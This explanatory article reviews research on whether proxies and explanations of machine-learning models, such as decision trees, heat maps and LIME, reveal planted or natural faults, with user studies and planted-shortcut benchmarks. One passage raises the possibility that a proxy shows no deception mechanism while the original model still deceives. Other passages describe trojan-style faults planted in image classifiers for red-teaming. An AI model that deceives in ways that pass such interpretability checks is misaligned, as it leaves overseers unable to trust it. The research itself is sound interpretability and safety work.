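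Simplifying a network can also make it look better than it is. In another version, the copy looked back only at the bracket with the highest score. It matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than the training data. On those, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the copy did slightly better. This is a serious problem for debugging because the copy doesn't make some of the original's errors.

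In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues used larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head (a component that looks back at earlier text) at a time. The simplified versions matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement fell most when they simplified a head that helps the network repeat names from earlier in the code. On characters in those names that the original predicted correctly, the simplified version matched it 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. Agreement was generally lower on characters the original got wrong, which are the ones someone debugging it would examine.

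More deeply nested Java, however, produced no noticeable gap. In a third task, turning instructions into commands, new combinations of words produced no gap and longer instructions produced only a small one. All the networks were small, so it is unclear how large the gaps would be in a modern language model. Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplification on more varied data would close some of the gaps, but the simplification could still omit a feature that the network represents weakly.

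### Changing one feature at a time

In the hospital example, a better test than counting matches is to delete the tag from each of the 40 tagged records, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the model and both proxies. The model's and proxy B's answers change from high-risk to low-risk on all 40 records, while proxy A's answers stay the same.

The tag's rarity no longer matters, because the tester can add it to as many untagged records as needed. The test also exposes the proxy that uses the ward instead of the tag, since its output doesn't change when the tag is added and the ward stays the same.

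For numerical outputs, the tester changes one feature of a case x to get x′, then compares the change in the model's output, f(x) − f(x′), with the change in the proxy's, g(x) − g(x′). The two changes should match in size and direction.

Chlenski and colleagues found a median squared correlation of 0.451 between language models' responses to deleted sentences. To interpret this figure, they compared it with the 0.175 they got by shuffling the responses and with the highest achievable value, which they estimated from repeated sampling to be at least 0.913. The models' responses were therefore related but far from identical.

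Their results also show that comparing two models' responses to deletions can give a different result from comparing their outputs. On questions that both models answered correctly, the outputs were only weakly correlated, but the median squared correlation for responses to deletions was above 0.5. A proxy trained to imitate its target might well match it more closely on both measures than these separately trained models matched each other.

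Changing one feature can produce a case that could never exist, such as a pregnant man. Burger measured how often this happens when software makes variants of real records by adding random noise. For census records with five numbers per person, including age, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses, about 73% of the variants were physically impossible. Preserving the correlations between features did not help.

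A likely reason is that most people have no capital gains or losses. Random noise makes each of those zeros negative about half the time, so at least one is negative in about three-quarters of the variants. Drawing the new values from similar real records avoids these impossible values. A model's response to an impossible record may have little to do with its predictions for actual patients.

The test can also miss a fault. If either the tag or the ward is enough for the model to classify a patient as high-risk, deleting the tag alone changes nothing. Finding such a fault requires changing features in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The bail data's 37 features form 666 pairs.

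### Comparing the proxies of a faulty and a clean model

You can also test whether a method for making proxies can reveal the fault. For the tag, you would train a second model on the same records with the tag removed, then make a proxy of each model using the same method and settings. If the tag appears only in the faulty model's proxy, the method can reveal this fault. If the method produces proxy A for both models, a reader can't tell the faulty model from the clean one from their proxies, even though agreement is at least 96% for both.

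Small changes in the training sample can produce a different tree, so a difference between just two trees may be luck. A careful tester would build perhaps 20 proxies of each model and count how many contain the tag. Without the tag, the second model may have learned to use the ward instead. The tester can check by changing only the ward and seeing whether the model's predictions change.

Researchers who plant a fault can also train a clean model for comparison. Finding one is harder for someone debugging a model already in use. They might use an earlier version, or retrain the model without the feature they think is at fault, if they already have one in mind.

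### Matching the steps inside the model

A proxy could pass all of these tests and still reach its answers by different steps from the model's. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. The proxies they discuss are mostly small networks that reconstruct a larger network's internal activity from a limited number of readable features, but the problem also applies to trees.

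Because two networks can produce the same output by different methods, a proxy may contain a mechanism that the original lacks. It is more dangerous when the proxy lacks a mechanism that the original contains. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who search a proxy for a mechanism that produces deception and find none. That result applies only to the proxy, and the original may still be deceptive. The survey recommends stating how much of the model an analysis covered and limiting the conclusion to that part.

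Its main proposal for checking and improving proxies is causal abstraction. A proxy is a causal abstraction of a model if its parts correspond to parts of the model, so that changing a part of one has the same effect as changing the matching part of the other. The test for this is called an interchange intervention. With proxy B and a neural network, it would go as follows:

1. Proxy B first checks whether a record has a tag. Researchers guess which units in the network store the answer.
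2. They run the network on a tagged record and save the activity of those units.
3. They run the network on an untagged, low-risk record, but replace the activity of those units with the saved activity.
4. They give proxy B the same untagged record and force its first step to answer "yes".

Proxy B and the network should now both return high-risk. If the network still returns low-risk, either the researchers picked the wrong units or the network doesn't work like proxy B. They repeat this with many pairs of records and count how often the proxy and the network match. Researchers can also use this comparison to train a proxy, rewarding it for matching the network after these swaps as well as on ordinary inputs.

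This is a much stronger test than agreement, but it requires access to the model's internals. A proxy trained only on outputs also doesn't show which units correspond to which step. Researchers who try enough groups of units will find some that match by chance, so they should confirm any match on new records.

Barez and colleagues call the approach promising and want a theory of how much two computations can differ at a given level of reconstruction. They warn that even careful explanations of a network's internals get revised. In 2023, researchers explained how networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Others replaced that explanation in 2024, and a broader explanation in 2025 covered both.

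### Explanations that a test could refute

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation must be falsifiable to be reliable for debugging, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. Falsifiability requires a cause that stays the same from case to case, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure. They think many current explanations of neural networks don't meet these requirements, because changing a supposed cause often affects several behaviours at once, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as changing something else.

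In their example, a model translates "the doctor" into masculine Spanish, and one neuron controls the choice. In the training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, which would be a bias worth fixing, or men, which would be harmless. Sentences like those in the training data can't settle the question, but a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse could. The tag and the ward present the same problem, and the solution is again to find or make cases where one appears without the other.

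Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none meets all three standards. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement and don't cover simple proxies trained on a model's outputs.

The standard may be too strict for the early stages of debugging. The weight LIME put on the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier wasn't a precise claim, but it led the researchers to count the right word. A hint like that is useful if someone turns it into a testable claim before changing the model.

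One testable version of proxy B's tag rule is that adding the tag to a low-risk record will make the model call it high-risk at least nine times out of ten. If the hospital adds the tag to 50 low-risk records and only three answers change, that claim is wrong, however closely proxy B agrees with the model. "The model relies on the tag" is too vague to test this way, because almost any result would fit it.

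## Testing whether explanations reveal a planted fault

A hospital that already suspects the tag can add it to some low-risk records and see whether the model's predictions change. Getting someone to suspect the tag in the first place is harder. Experiments with planted faults test whether an explanation helps people suspect the fault.

### The procedure

With the tag as the planted fault, the test would go as follows:

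1. Choose the fault. The experimenters add the tag to most of the high-risk patients' training records and to few of the others.
2. Train a faulty model on those records, and a clean model on records where the tag is equally common in both groups.
3. Confirm that the faulty model relies on the tag and the clean model doesn't.
4. Explain both models, using the same method and settings.
5. Count hits and false alarms. A hit is an explanation of a faulty model that points to the tag. A false alarm is an explanation of a clean model that does the same.

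If the explanation is a decision tree trained as a proxy, "points to the tag" could mean that the tree splits on it.

In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) argue that a planted fault should be easy for a model to learn but hard for people to spot in the raw data. They criticise an earlier dataset in which the word "text" was inserted at a random point in positive film reviews and "video" in negative ones, because the sentences no longer made sense and anyone reading a few of them would notice. They instead deleted every negative review containing the word "movie" from the training data. The remaining reviews read normally, but "movie" had become a sign of a positive review.

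The third step matters because a model may ignore a planted fault. An explanation that leaves the fault out would then be correct, but the experimenters would count it as a miss. Idahl and colleagues checked their model on test reviews containing "movie". It got 47.5% right, about what guessing would achieve, so it had learned the shortcut. Two models can learn different shortcuts from the same data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested ten features that correlated with the labels in a large set of sentence pairs. The language model BERT relied on nine of them, and a similar model, RoBERTa, relied on six.

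An invented example shows why the last step needs clean models. Suppose experimenters explain 100 faulty models and 100 clean ones using three methods.

| Method | Hits on 100 faulty models | False alarms on 100 clean models | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blames the tag | 100 | 100 | 0 points |
| Never blames the tag | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| Sometimes blames the tag | 70 | 10 | 60 points |

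An experiment with only faulty models would rank the first method highest, even though its output is the same for every model and can't distinguish faulty models from clean ones. Only the third method is useful, but most of its alarms could be wrong in practice, where faulty models may be rarer. If 50 models in 1,000 relied on the tag, the third method would flag 35 of them along with 95 clean ones, so only 27% of its alarms would be right.

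### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted faults by where they occur. A fault in the data might be a shortcut or a batch of wrong labels. A fault in the model might be a coding mistake that resets some of its weights to random values. A fault in the test input occurs when a model receives something unlike its training data, such as a picture of a shirt given to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits.

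They planted faults of all three kinds in image classifiers and tried 15 explanation methods. Each method produced a heat map, which scores the parts of an image by how much they contributed to the output. Most of the methods use the network's internals, but two, LIME and KernelSHAP, fit a simple local proxy to its outputs.

Researchers planted a shortcut by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They then compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked the whole background and none of the animal, using a similarity score that gives identical maps 1 and random ones almost 0. LIME scored 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58. The best method scored 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

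Every method scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, but that map was weighted by what the same method highlighted when shown the background alone. The score therefore partly rewards a method for being consistent with itself. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify this fault, which seems fair for most of them. But they scored only the faulty network's maps, so the result doesn't show whether the methods would also indicate the fault in a network without it.

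The same methods did worse on other faults. When the team flipped a tenth of the training labels, the heat map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as the map from a network trained with the correct label. The maps from several methods also barely changed when the team randomised the network's upper layers.

The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photos, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median ratings for three types of heat map were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most people said the background model's heat maps hadn't highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly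 because its predictions were visibly wrong.

Checking a model's predictions is a poor way to find a shortcut, because the model still gives the right answer wherever the shortcut holds. Adebayo and colleagues point out that participants may have relied on predictions because they could recognise the dogs themselves, and might behave differently on an unfamiliar task. Every participant saw heat maps, so the study can't show how much difference the maps made.

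### Shortcuts unknown to the user

In the birds-and-dogs test, the experimenters knew to check the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) removed that advantage in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

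They planted three signals, one at a time: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They did this in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on children in the pre-puberty group. To measure how much a network relied on a signal, they took images without it that the network had not placed in the linked class, added the signal, and calculated

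reliance = share of those images that the network now places in the linked class

They called a network faulty if this score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three. They used three measures to compare heat maps. The table gives the range of results across four heat-map methods for hand X-rays.

| Measure | Heat maps compared | Good result | Tag | Blur |
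|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty network on images with the signal, against an ideal map marking only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and normal networks, on images without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Faulty and normal networks, on images with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heat maps marked a tag fairly well but hardly marked a blurred background, even though the experimenters knew where it was. Guided backpropagation had the highest score for finding a known tag but also the worst false-alarm score, much like the method in the invented table that always marks the tag. The problem was even clearer in the dog photos, where the plainest method's heat maps for the normal network were slightly closer to the ideal "only the tag" map (0.76) than its heat maps for the faulty network (0.71).

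The middle row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, and three of the four methods score in that range for the tag. So the faulty network's maps did look different from the normal network's, even on images without a tag. But two normal networks might also produce rather different maps, and the measure has no baseline for that. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods still don't reveal an unknown tag. They may be right, since a user could see an odd heat map without learning what was wrong.

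The team tested two other kinds of explanation. One measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes when someone thought to test for them, and it raised few false alarms. It detected the blur less reliably, and scores for other concepts did not reveal the fault. The other kind lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It was useful only if the user chose a test image containing the signal. To compute the influence, the team used a simple proxy trained to imitate the network, whose outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. Some of this method's failures could therefore be due to the proxy.

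Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a model for deployment. The experimenters warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
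| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and concept scores, which is the result the paper emphasises. The comparison with no explanation is a little more encouraging. Without a warning, every type of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper reports these drops as statistically significant. The drop means little for influential training images, because the normal model's rating also fell to 3. Heat maps and concept scores lowered only the faulty model's rating, so they seem to have given people some reason for doubt, though not enough to reject the model.

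### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that similarity scores like these are hard to interpret. In one of their tests, heat maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while perfect heat maps scored 1.000. The scores also can't be compared between heat maps and other kinds of explanation, because each kind needs its own measure of similarity.

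The Explainer Divergence Score measures how well a classifier, rather than a human user, can detect a planted fault from explanations. For each planted signal, 100 faulty and 100 clean networks were trained. The classifier was trained on explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then used explanations of the other 60 networks to predict which were faulty. The score is the classifier's accuracy on those 60, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

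The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss, measured in bits, would be

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of faulty networks and those of clean ones. D is 0 if the two sets look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers usually fell too far short of the ideal for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

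On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, heat maps scored between 0.987 and 1.00 for a planted square, a stripe and random noise. On flat shapes, they scored between 0.72 and 0.83. The classifier did well even on pictures that lacked the planted signal and belonged to a class unconnected with it. For three-dimensional shapes, it was right on at least 98% of these pictures, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heat maps that would alert a person to the fault.

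So heat maps can contain information about a shortcut that users fail to notice. This only partly answers the 2022 study, because the classifier was trained on 70 networks that had the same planted fault and were labelled as faulty. An engineer debugging one network has no such examples. A high score also doesn't mean that the explanation identifies the fault, since training on a shortcut may change a network's heat maps in some general way. The score is more useful for ruling methods out, because if a well-trained classifier can't tell the explanations apart, a person probably can't either.

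### Heat maps that mark a harmless watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested false alarms on photos of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the photos. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half the photos of each animal, and in the third it never appeared. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, as their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar photos to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

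Clark and colleagues then applied five heat-map methods to test photos with the watermark. The methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, whichever version the network had trained on. Across all the networks, whether a test photo had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or noise in training explained 2% to 3%. An edge-detecting filter, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

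A heat map that highlights the watermark may be faithful even when the network was trained without watermarks. Those networks' AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test photos had watermarks, so the watermarks did affect them. The heat map could still mislead someone who takes it as evidence of a shortcut. The argument for faithfulness is weaker for the networks trained with balanced watermarks, whose AUC was about 0.89 whether or not the test photos had watermarks.

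This finding may be compatible with the near-perfect scores that Cardozo and colleagues found, because the two teams measured different things. Clark's team added up the importance inside the watermark, which is roughly what a person looking at the map would notice, while Cardozo's classifier could use every pixel. Heat maps from faulty and clean networks might therefore differ subtly even though both mark the watermark.

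### Planted coughs

Most of this evidence concerns heat maps computed from a network's internals, and proxies may behave differently. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) tested proxies on sound in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*. They added a cough to every clip labelled "happy" in a set of emotional speech recordings. The network's AUC for detecting happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which suggests it had learned to use the coughs.

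To explain one prediction, the team cut the clip into pieces a tenth of a second long and made about 3,000 variants with some of the pieces silenced. They ran the network on every variant and trained a random forest to predict the network's score from which pieces were silenced. The forest is a local proxy, but people see only the importance it gives each piece, not its trees. The importance scores located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92, meaning that a piece with a cough outranked a piece without one about 92% of the time.

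That is a good hit rate, but there is no false-alarm rate to compare it with. In the one clip the paper shows for both networks, the explanation of the clean network focused on the word "great" but also gave the cough some importance. Bolaños and colleagues reasonably suggest that the cough did affect the clean network, whose training data contained few coughs. A developer who didn't know which network was clean would need to compare how much importance the explanations of each gave to coughs across many clips.

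On five tasks where the team knew when the relevant sound occurred, forest proxies located it better than linear proxies of the kind LIME uses. Scoring explanations by deletion, which measured how far the network's score fell after the team removed the most important pieces, could give a different ranking. On a task that involved counting drum hits, SHAP came first by deletion but last at locating the hits.

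### Four ways to set the task

Idahl and colleagues sort earlier experiments into four designs, which differ in what the user does and what counts as success:

- **Identify and trust.** People see a faulty model's predictions and explanations, say what is wrong with its reasoning, and decide whether to trust it.
- **Compare models.** People see explanations of two models that do equally well on validation data and choose one. They succeed if they pick the one without the fault.
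- **Identify and improve.** People mark inputs that the model shouldn't use, and the experimenters measure how much the model improves after they act on this.
- **Data contamination.** The experimenters corrupt some of the training data, for instance by flipping 10% of the labels, and count how many of the bad examples the explanations help people find.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a well-known experiment of the first kind in their paper on LIME. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the other two misclassified a husky in snow and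 a wolf without snow.

The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

This is a large change, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of looking at the same photos again. Asking the same question twice may also have hinted to students that their first answer was wrong. And because there was no clean classifier, students who had become suspicious of everything would have appeared to succeed. A second group could have looked at the photos twice without explanations, and both groups could have judged a clean classifier as well.

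The choice of photos also made the fault easier to find, since the ten included both telltale errors. Idahl and colleagues think experimenters often overlook this problem. In their dataset, the "movie" shortcut affected fewer than 3.3% of the reviews, so someone who read ten random explanations would have less than a 30% chance of seeing one for an affected review. An experiment limited to affected cases tests only whether people recognise a fault when they see it.

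Explanations of cases without the planted signal may sometimes help reveal the fault, though the evidence conflicts. For *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a red square on training photos of sheep but not on the test photos. Heat maps of misclassified sheep mainly highlighted the animal, and the researchers concluded that heat maps can't show a patch that isn't in the picture. But in a demonstration for *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network had learned to associate a white square in the top-left corner with "automobile". On pictures without the square, one heat-map method still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, and another 56%. The square's absence may also affect a network's prediction.

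### What planted faults leave out

Planted faults tend to be stronger and more visible than natural ones. Adebayo's 2022 study used only networks that changed their answer more than 85% of the time when the signal was added. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted faults in an image classifier. Pasted-on patches such as a smiley face triggered the wrong answer at least 92% of the time. Ordinary objects in the photo were much weaker triggers. For example, a fork made the network answer "cicada" in 31% of cases.

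Even the strong faults were hard to find. Casper and colleagues gave 16 heat-map methods images that contained the patches, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking where the patch was. A heat map can only explain an image that someone supplies, and in practice a user might not have one that contains the patch. The team therefore also tested tools that generate new images to make the model give a chosen answer. These tools did better but left much room for improvement.

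Natural faults may also be invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists medical shortcuts that a doctor could recognise, such as chest drains and skin markings, but cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from scans in which experts see no sign of it. A heat map could mark the right area of such a scan and the doctor could still learn nothing from it. A natural shortcut can also have so little effect on accuracy that ordinary tests miss it, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) found. Experimenters who confirm a fault only by a drop in accuracy would leave out such faults.

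Real models probably have several faults, and one may hide another. A user who finds the hospital tag may stop looking, or a short proxy may include the tag but leave out a second, weaker shortcut. Casper and colleagues planted twelve faults in a single network, some of which needed a combination of features. A strawberry patch, for example, made the network label a red wolf as a goose but was not meant to affect other animals. They scored the search for each fault separately, so the results don't show whether finding one makes it harder to find the rest.

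Experimenters can keep the planted faults secret from the people searching for them. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) added four secret faults to this benchmark and let entrants look for them by any means. Secrecy prevents entrants from tuning a method to a known fault, but the test still covers only faults that someone thought to plant.

Testing explanations on correlations that already exist in the data is closer to real debugging than planting a fault. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose simple patterns in the training text, such as the presence of a negation word, and kept those that predicted a label. They then edited sentences to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. Experimenters could score explanations against the resulting list of natural faults. On a sentiment task, the procedure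 found patterns in the data but none that the classifier relied on, so experimenters could use those patterns to count false alarms. But the list is only as complete as the language model's proposals, so an explanation that pointed to a real fault missing from it would be wrongly scored as a mistake.

A network may not learn a shortcut planted in its training data. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used pairs of sounds that often occur together, such as applause and laughter. For each of five pairs, they trained one network on clips where the target sound came with its companion and another on clips without the companion. Four of the five networks trained with the companion did worse when it was absent, which showed that they had learned the shortcut. The fifth, trained on dogs with clocks, had not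 learned it.

The team used random-forest proxies to find the important moments in each clip, had six audio models describe them, and had a language model turn the descriptions into a short list of concepts. The shortcut appeared in the lists for three of the four networks that had learned one. The fourth network relied on wind to recognise birds, but its list included "bird chirping" and a vague "continuous sound", not wind. The companion sound did not appear in the lists for the networks trained without it, or in the list for the dog-and-clock network.

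By that count there were no false alarms. But for the supposedly clean applause network, the list was "beep", "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion", and more of the audio models supported "beep" than "applause". Bolaños and colleagues attributed "explosion" to the audio models misclassifying applause. They traced "beep" to music cut off abruptly, and found that 21 of the 30 applause clips had labels related to crowds. The method may have found shortcuts that nobody planted, which they present as a strength, but they didn't test whether the network relied on crowd noise or cut-off music. Comparing its performance on applause with and without those sounds, as they did for laughter, would show whether these were natural faults or false alarms.

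## What people can do with a proxy in front of them

Some of the 54 people who tested dog-breed classifiers were willing to recommend a model even when its explanation pointed to a fault. Researchers therefore have to give people a task to find out whether an explanation helps them, and most experiments use one of four tasks. The table shows how each task would work for the hospital model that labels every tagged patient high-risk.

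| Task | What the person does | Ability it measures | Closest step in debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Says which label the model will give a new patient | Anticipating the model's behaviour | None directly, though it helps to know what to expect |
| Edit | Changes a record so that the label changes | Knowing something the output depends on | Testing a suspected cause |
| Notice | Rejects a label that is wrong | Judging the case independently of the model | Noticing that something is wrong |
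| Name the cause | Says that the tag is responsible | Diagnosis | Finding the cause |

A person can do well at one task and badly at another. A person who overlooked the tag would still match the model on 96% of the patients, as proxy A does. A doctor might see that a tagged patient is healthy and reject the label without knowing what caused the error. Someone who changes a label by lowering the recorded blood pressure has found something the model depends on, but not a fault, because a risk model should use blood pressure.

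Some experiments fall between these tasks. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the experimenters change the input themselves, and people predict the model's new answer with and without the model's own explanation.

### Predicting and editing hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested a global proxy on both prediction and editing. Using 1,600 hotel reviews, they trained BERT to distinguish genuine TripAdvisor reviews from fake ones written by crowdworkers. BERT classifies 89.8% correctly and people only about 60%, so participants have few reliable ideas of their own about how to spot a fake.

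The study had 173 participants, about 25 in each of seven groups. Five groups worked with BERT and two with a linear model. Each participant went through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in a session of about 90 minutes. A test review came after every two training reviews so that people had less time to forget.

For each review, participants first guessed whether the model had classified it as genuine or fake. They then saw the model's prediction and confidence, and had three minutes to edit the review to lower that confidence or change the prediction. The confidence updated after each edit. Participants could turn "My husband and I" into "We", but they couldn't change what the review said about the stay. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each person saw the model's output for roughly 225 different texts.

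During training, most groups also saw highlights on the words that an explanation method considered important. In the test phase the highlights disappeared, though the live confidence score stayed. The five BERT groups differed in what they saw during training:

- One group saw no explanation.
- One saw highlights from LIME's local proxies.
- One saw highlights from integrated gradients, a method that scores words using the network's internals.
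- One saw highlights from a single global proxy. To make it, Arora and colleagues ran BERT on 13,700 more hotel reviews and trained a linear model on its answers. The proxy agreed with BERT on 88.2% of those reviews.
- One saw the same proxy highlights plus a list of 40 words, the 20 with the largest weights towards "fake" and the 20 with the largest weights towards "genuine".

| Explanation of BERT during training | Correct guesses | Answers changed, training | Answers changed, test | Drop in confidence, test |
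|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Global proxy | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Global proxy and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

In the test phase, only the group with the word list clearly beat the group without explanations. After adjusting for differences between the sets of reviews, Arora and colleagues estimated its lead at 18.7 percentage points for changed answers (95% interval 10.8 to 26.6) and 14.3 points for the drop in confidence (8.7 to 19.9). The group with only the proxy's highlights led by 7.3 and 5.0 points, but both intervals include zero. The paper's text describes the highlights alone as a success in this phase, which is a little generous.

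LIME failed even though people used its highlights. With LIME, 67% of the first word substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with 47% with the proxy. But changing the words LIME highlighted affected BERT's confidence less than changing the words the proxy highlighted.

The list may have helped because it applied to every review. People learn from a highlight about a word in the current review, and that word may never come up again. Results from the two groups that worked with the linear model fit this explanation. One group had no list but saw highlights based on the model's exact weights, which are as faithful as an explanation can be. Its lead in changed answers during the test was only 2.6 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 8.4.

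No participant received a list of words compiled from LIME, so the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of a global proxy from the benefit of a list. Comparing the proxy's highlights with LIME's is fairer, and the proxy did better there too, with 21.3% of answers changed against 7.7% for LIME.

The training phase may be closer to real debugging, since a developer can keep the explanation open. In that phase, people who could see the linear model's exact weights changed its answer 36.7% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those who couldn't. But people can replace the darkest highlighted word without learning anything about the model, a shortcut that the test phase rules out.

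None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses, even for the linear model. Every group guessed between 53% and 61% correctly, where chance is about 50%. The group that edited best guessed slightly worse than the group without explanations. Arora and colleagues suggest that editing is easier because it takes only a few influential words, whereas predicting means weighing all the words against each other. Hase and Bansal used only the prediction task in a 2020 study, and found no clear benefit from five explanation methods on text. If Arora and colleagues had also used only that task, they would have concluded that the proxy was useless.

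### Does manipulating a model show understanding of its faults?

In one sense, each changed answer in this study exposes an error. A fake review is still fake after someone replaces "My husband and I" with "We", so if BERT was right before the edit and changes its answer, it is now wrong. The participants were therefore finding ways to make BERT fail, which is useful to anyone who wants to make it more robust.

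But people can do this without knowing whether the model should be using the words they change. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used the same reviews, which are all about Chicago hotels. The word "Chicago" is strongly associated with the fake reviews, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. That could be a real sign of invention, or a quirk of these crowdworkers that wouldn't help catch a professional faker. Deleting "Chicago" would lower the model's confidence in either case. To decide whether the word is a shortcut, someone has to know how the dataset was made or test the model on other fakes.

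Arora and colleagues did not ask participants which words the model was wrong to use, so their results don't measure diagnosis. If the model had a planted shortcut, experimenters could count how often people picked the planted word to edit and how often they said it shouldn't matter.

It is also unclear how much Arora's participants learned about BERT itself. Lai and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were fake. Tutorials and explanations drawn from a linear model helped them more than those drawn from BERT, although BERT was more accurate. The linear model was trained on the true labels, so people were learning about fake reviews in general rather than about BERT. A list of its top words might also have helped Arora's participants manipulate BERT.

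### Catching mistakes one case at a time

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more often when they can read the model. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. They all saw the same apartments and the same predictions (with a small exception for one apartment). The model used either two or eight features, and the screen either showed its weights or hid them.

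In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the two-feature model's weights were best at predicting its output. Those who could see the eight-feature model's weights were the worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. Most proxies are larger than a linear model with eight terms.

The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the size of the apartment, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

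In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a possible reason by showing some participants a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, the weights again made people worse at correcting the price, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference when the message appeared. They think the extra numbers distract people from the apartment itself.

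These participants saw the model that made the predictions. A proxy would show just as many numbers and add errors of its own, so it seems unlikely to do better. The harm looks easy to prevent, though, either by warning people about unusual cases or by having them make their own estimate first.

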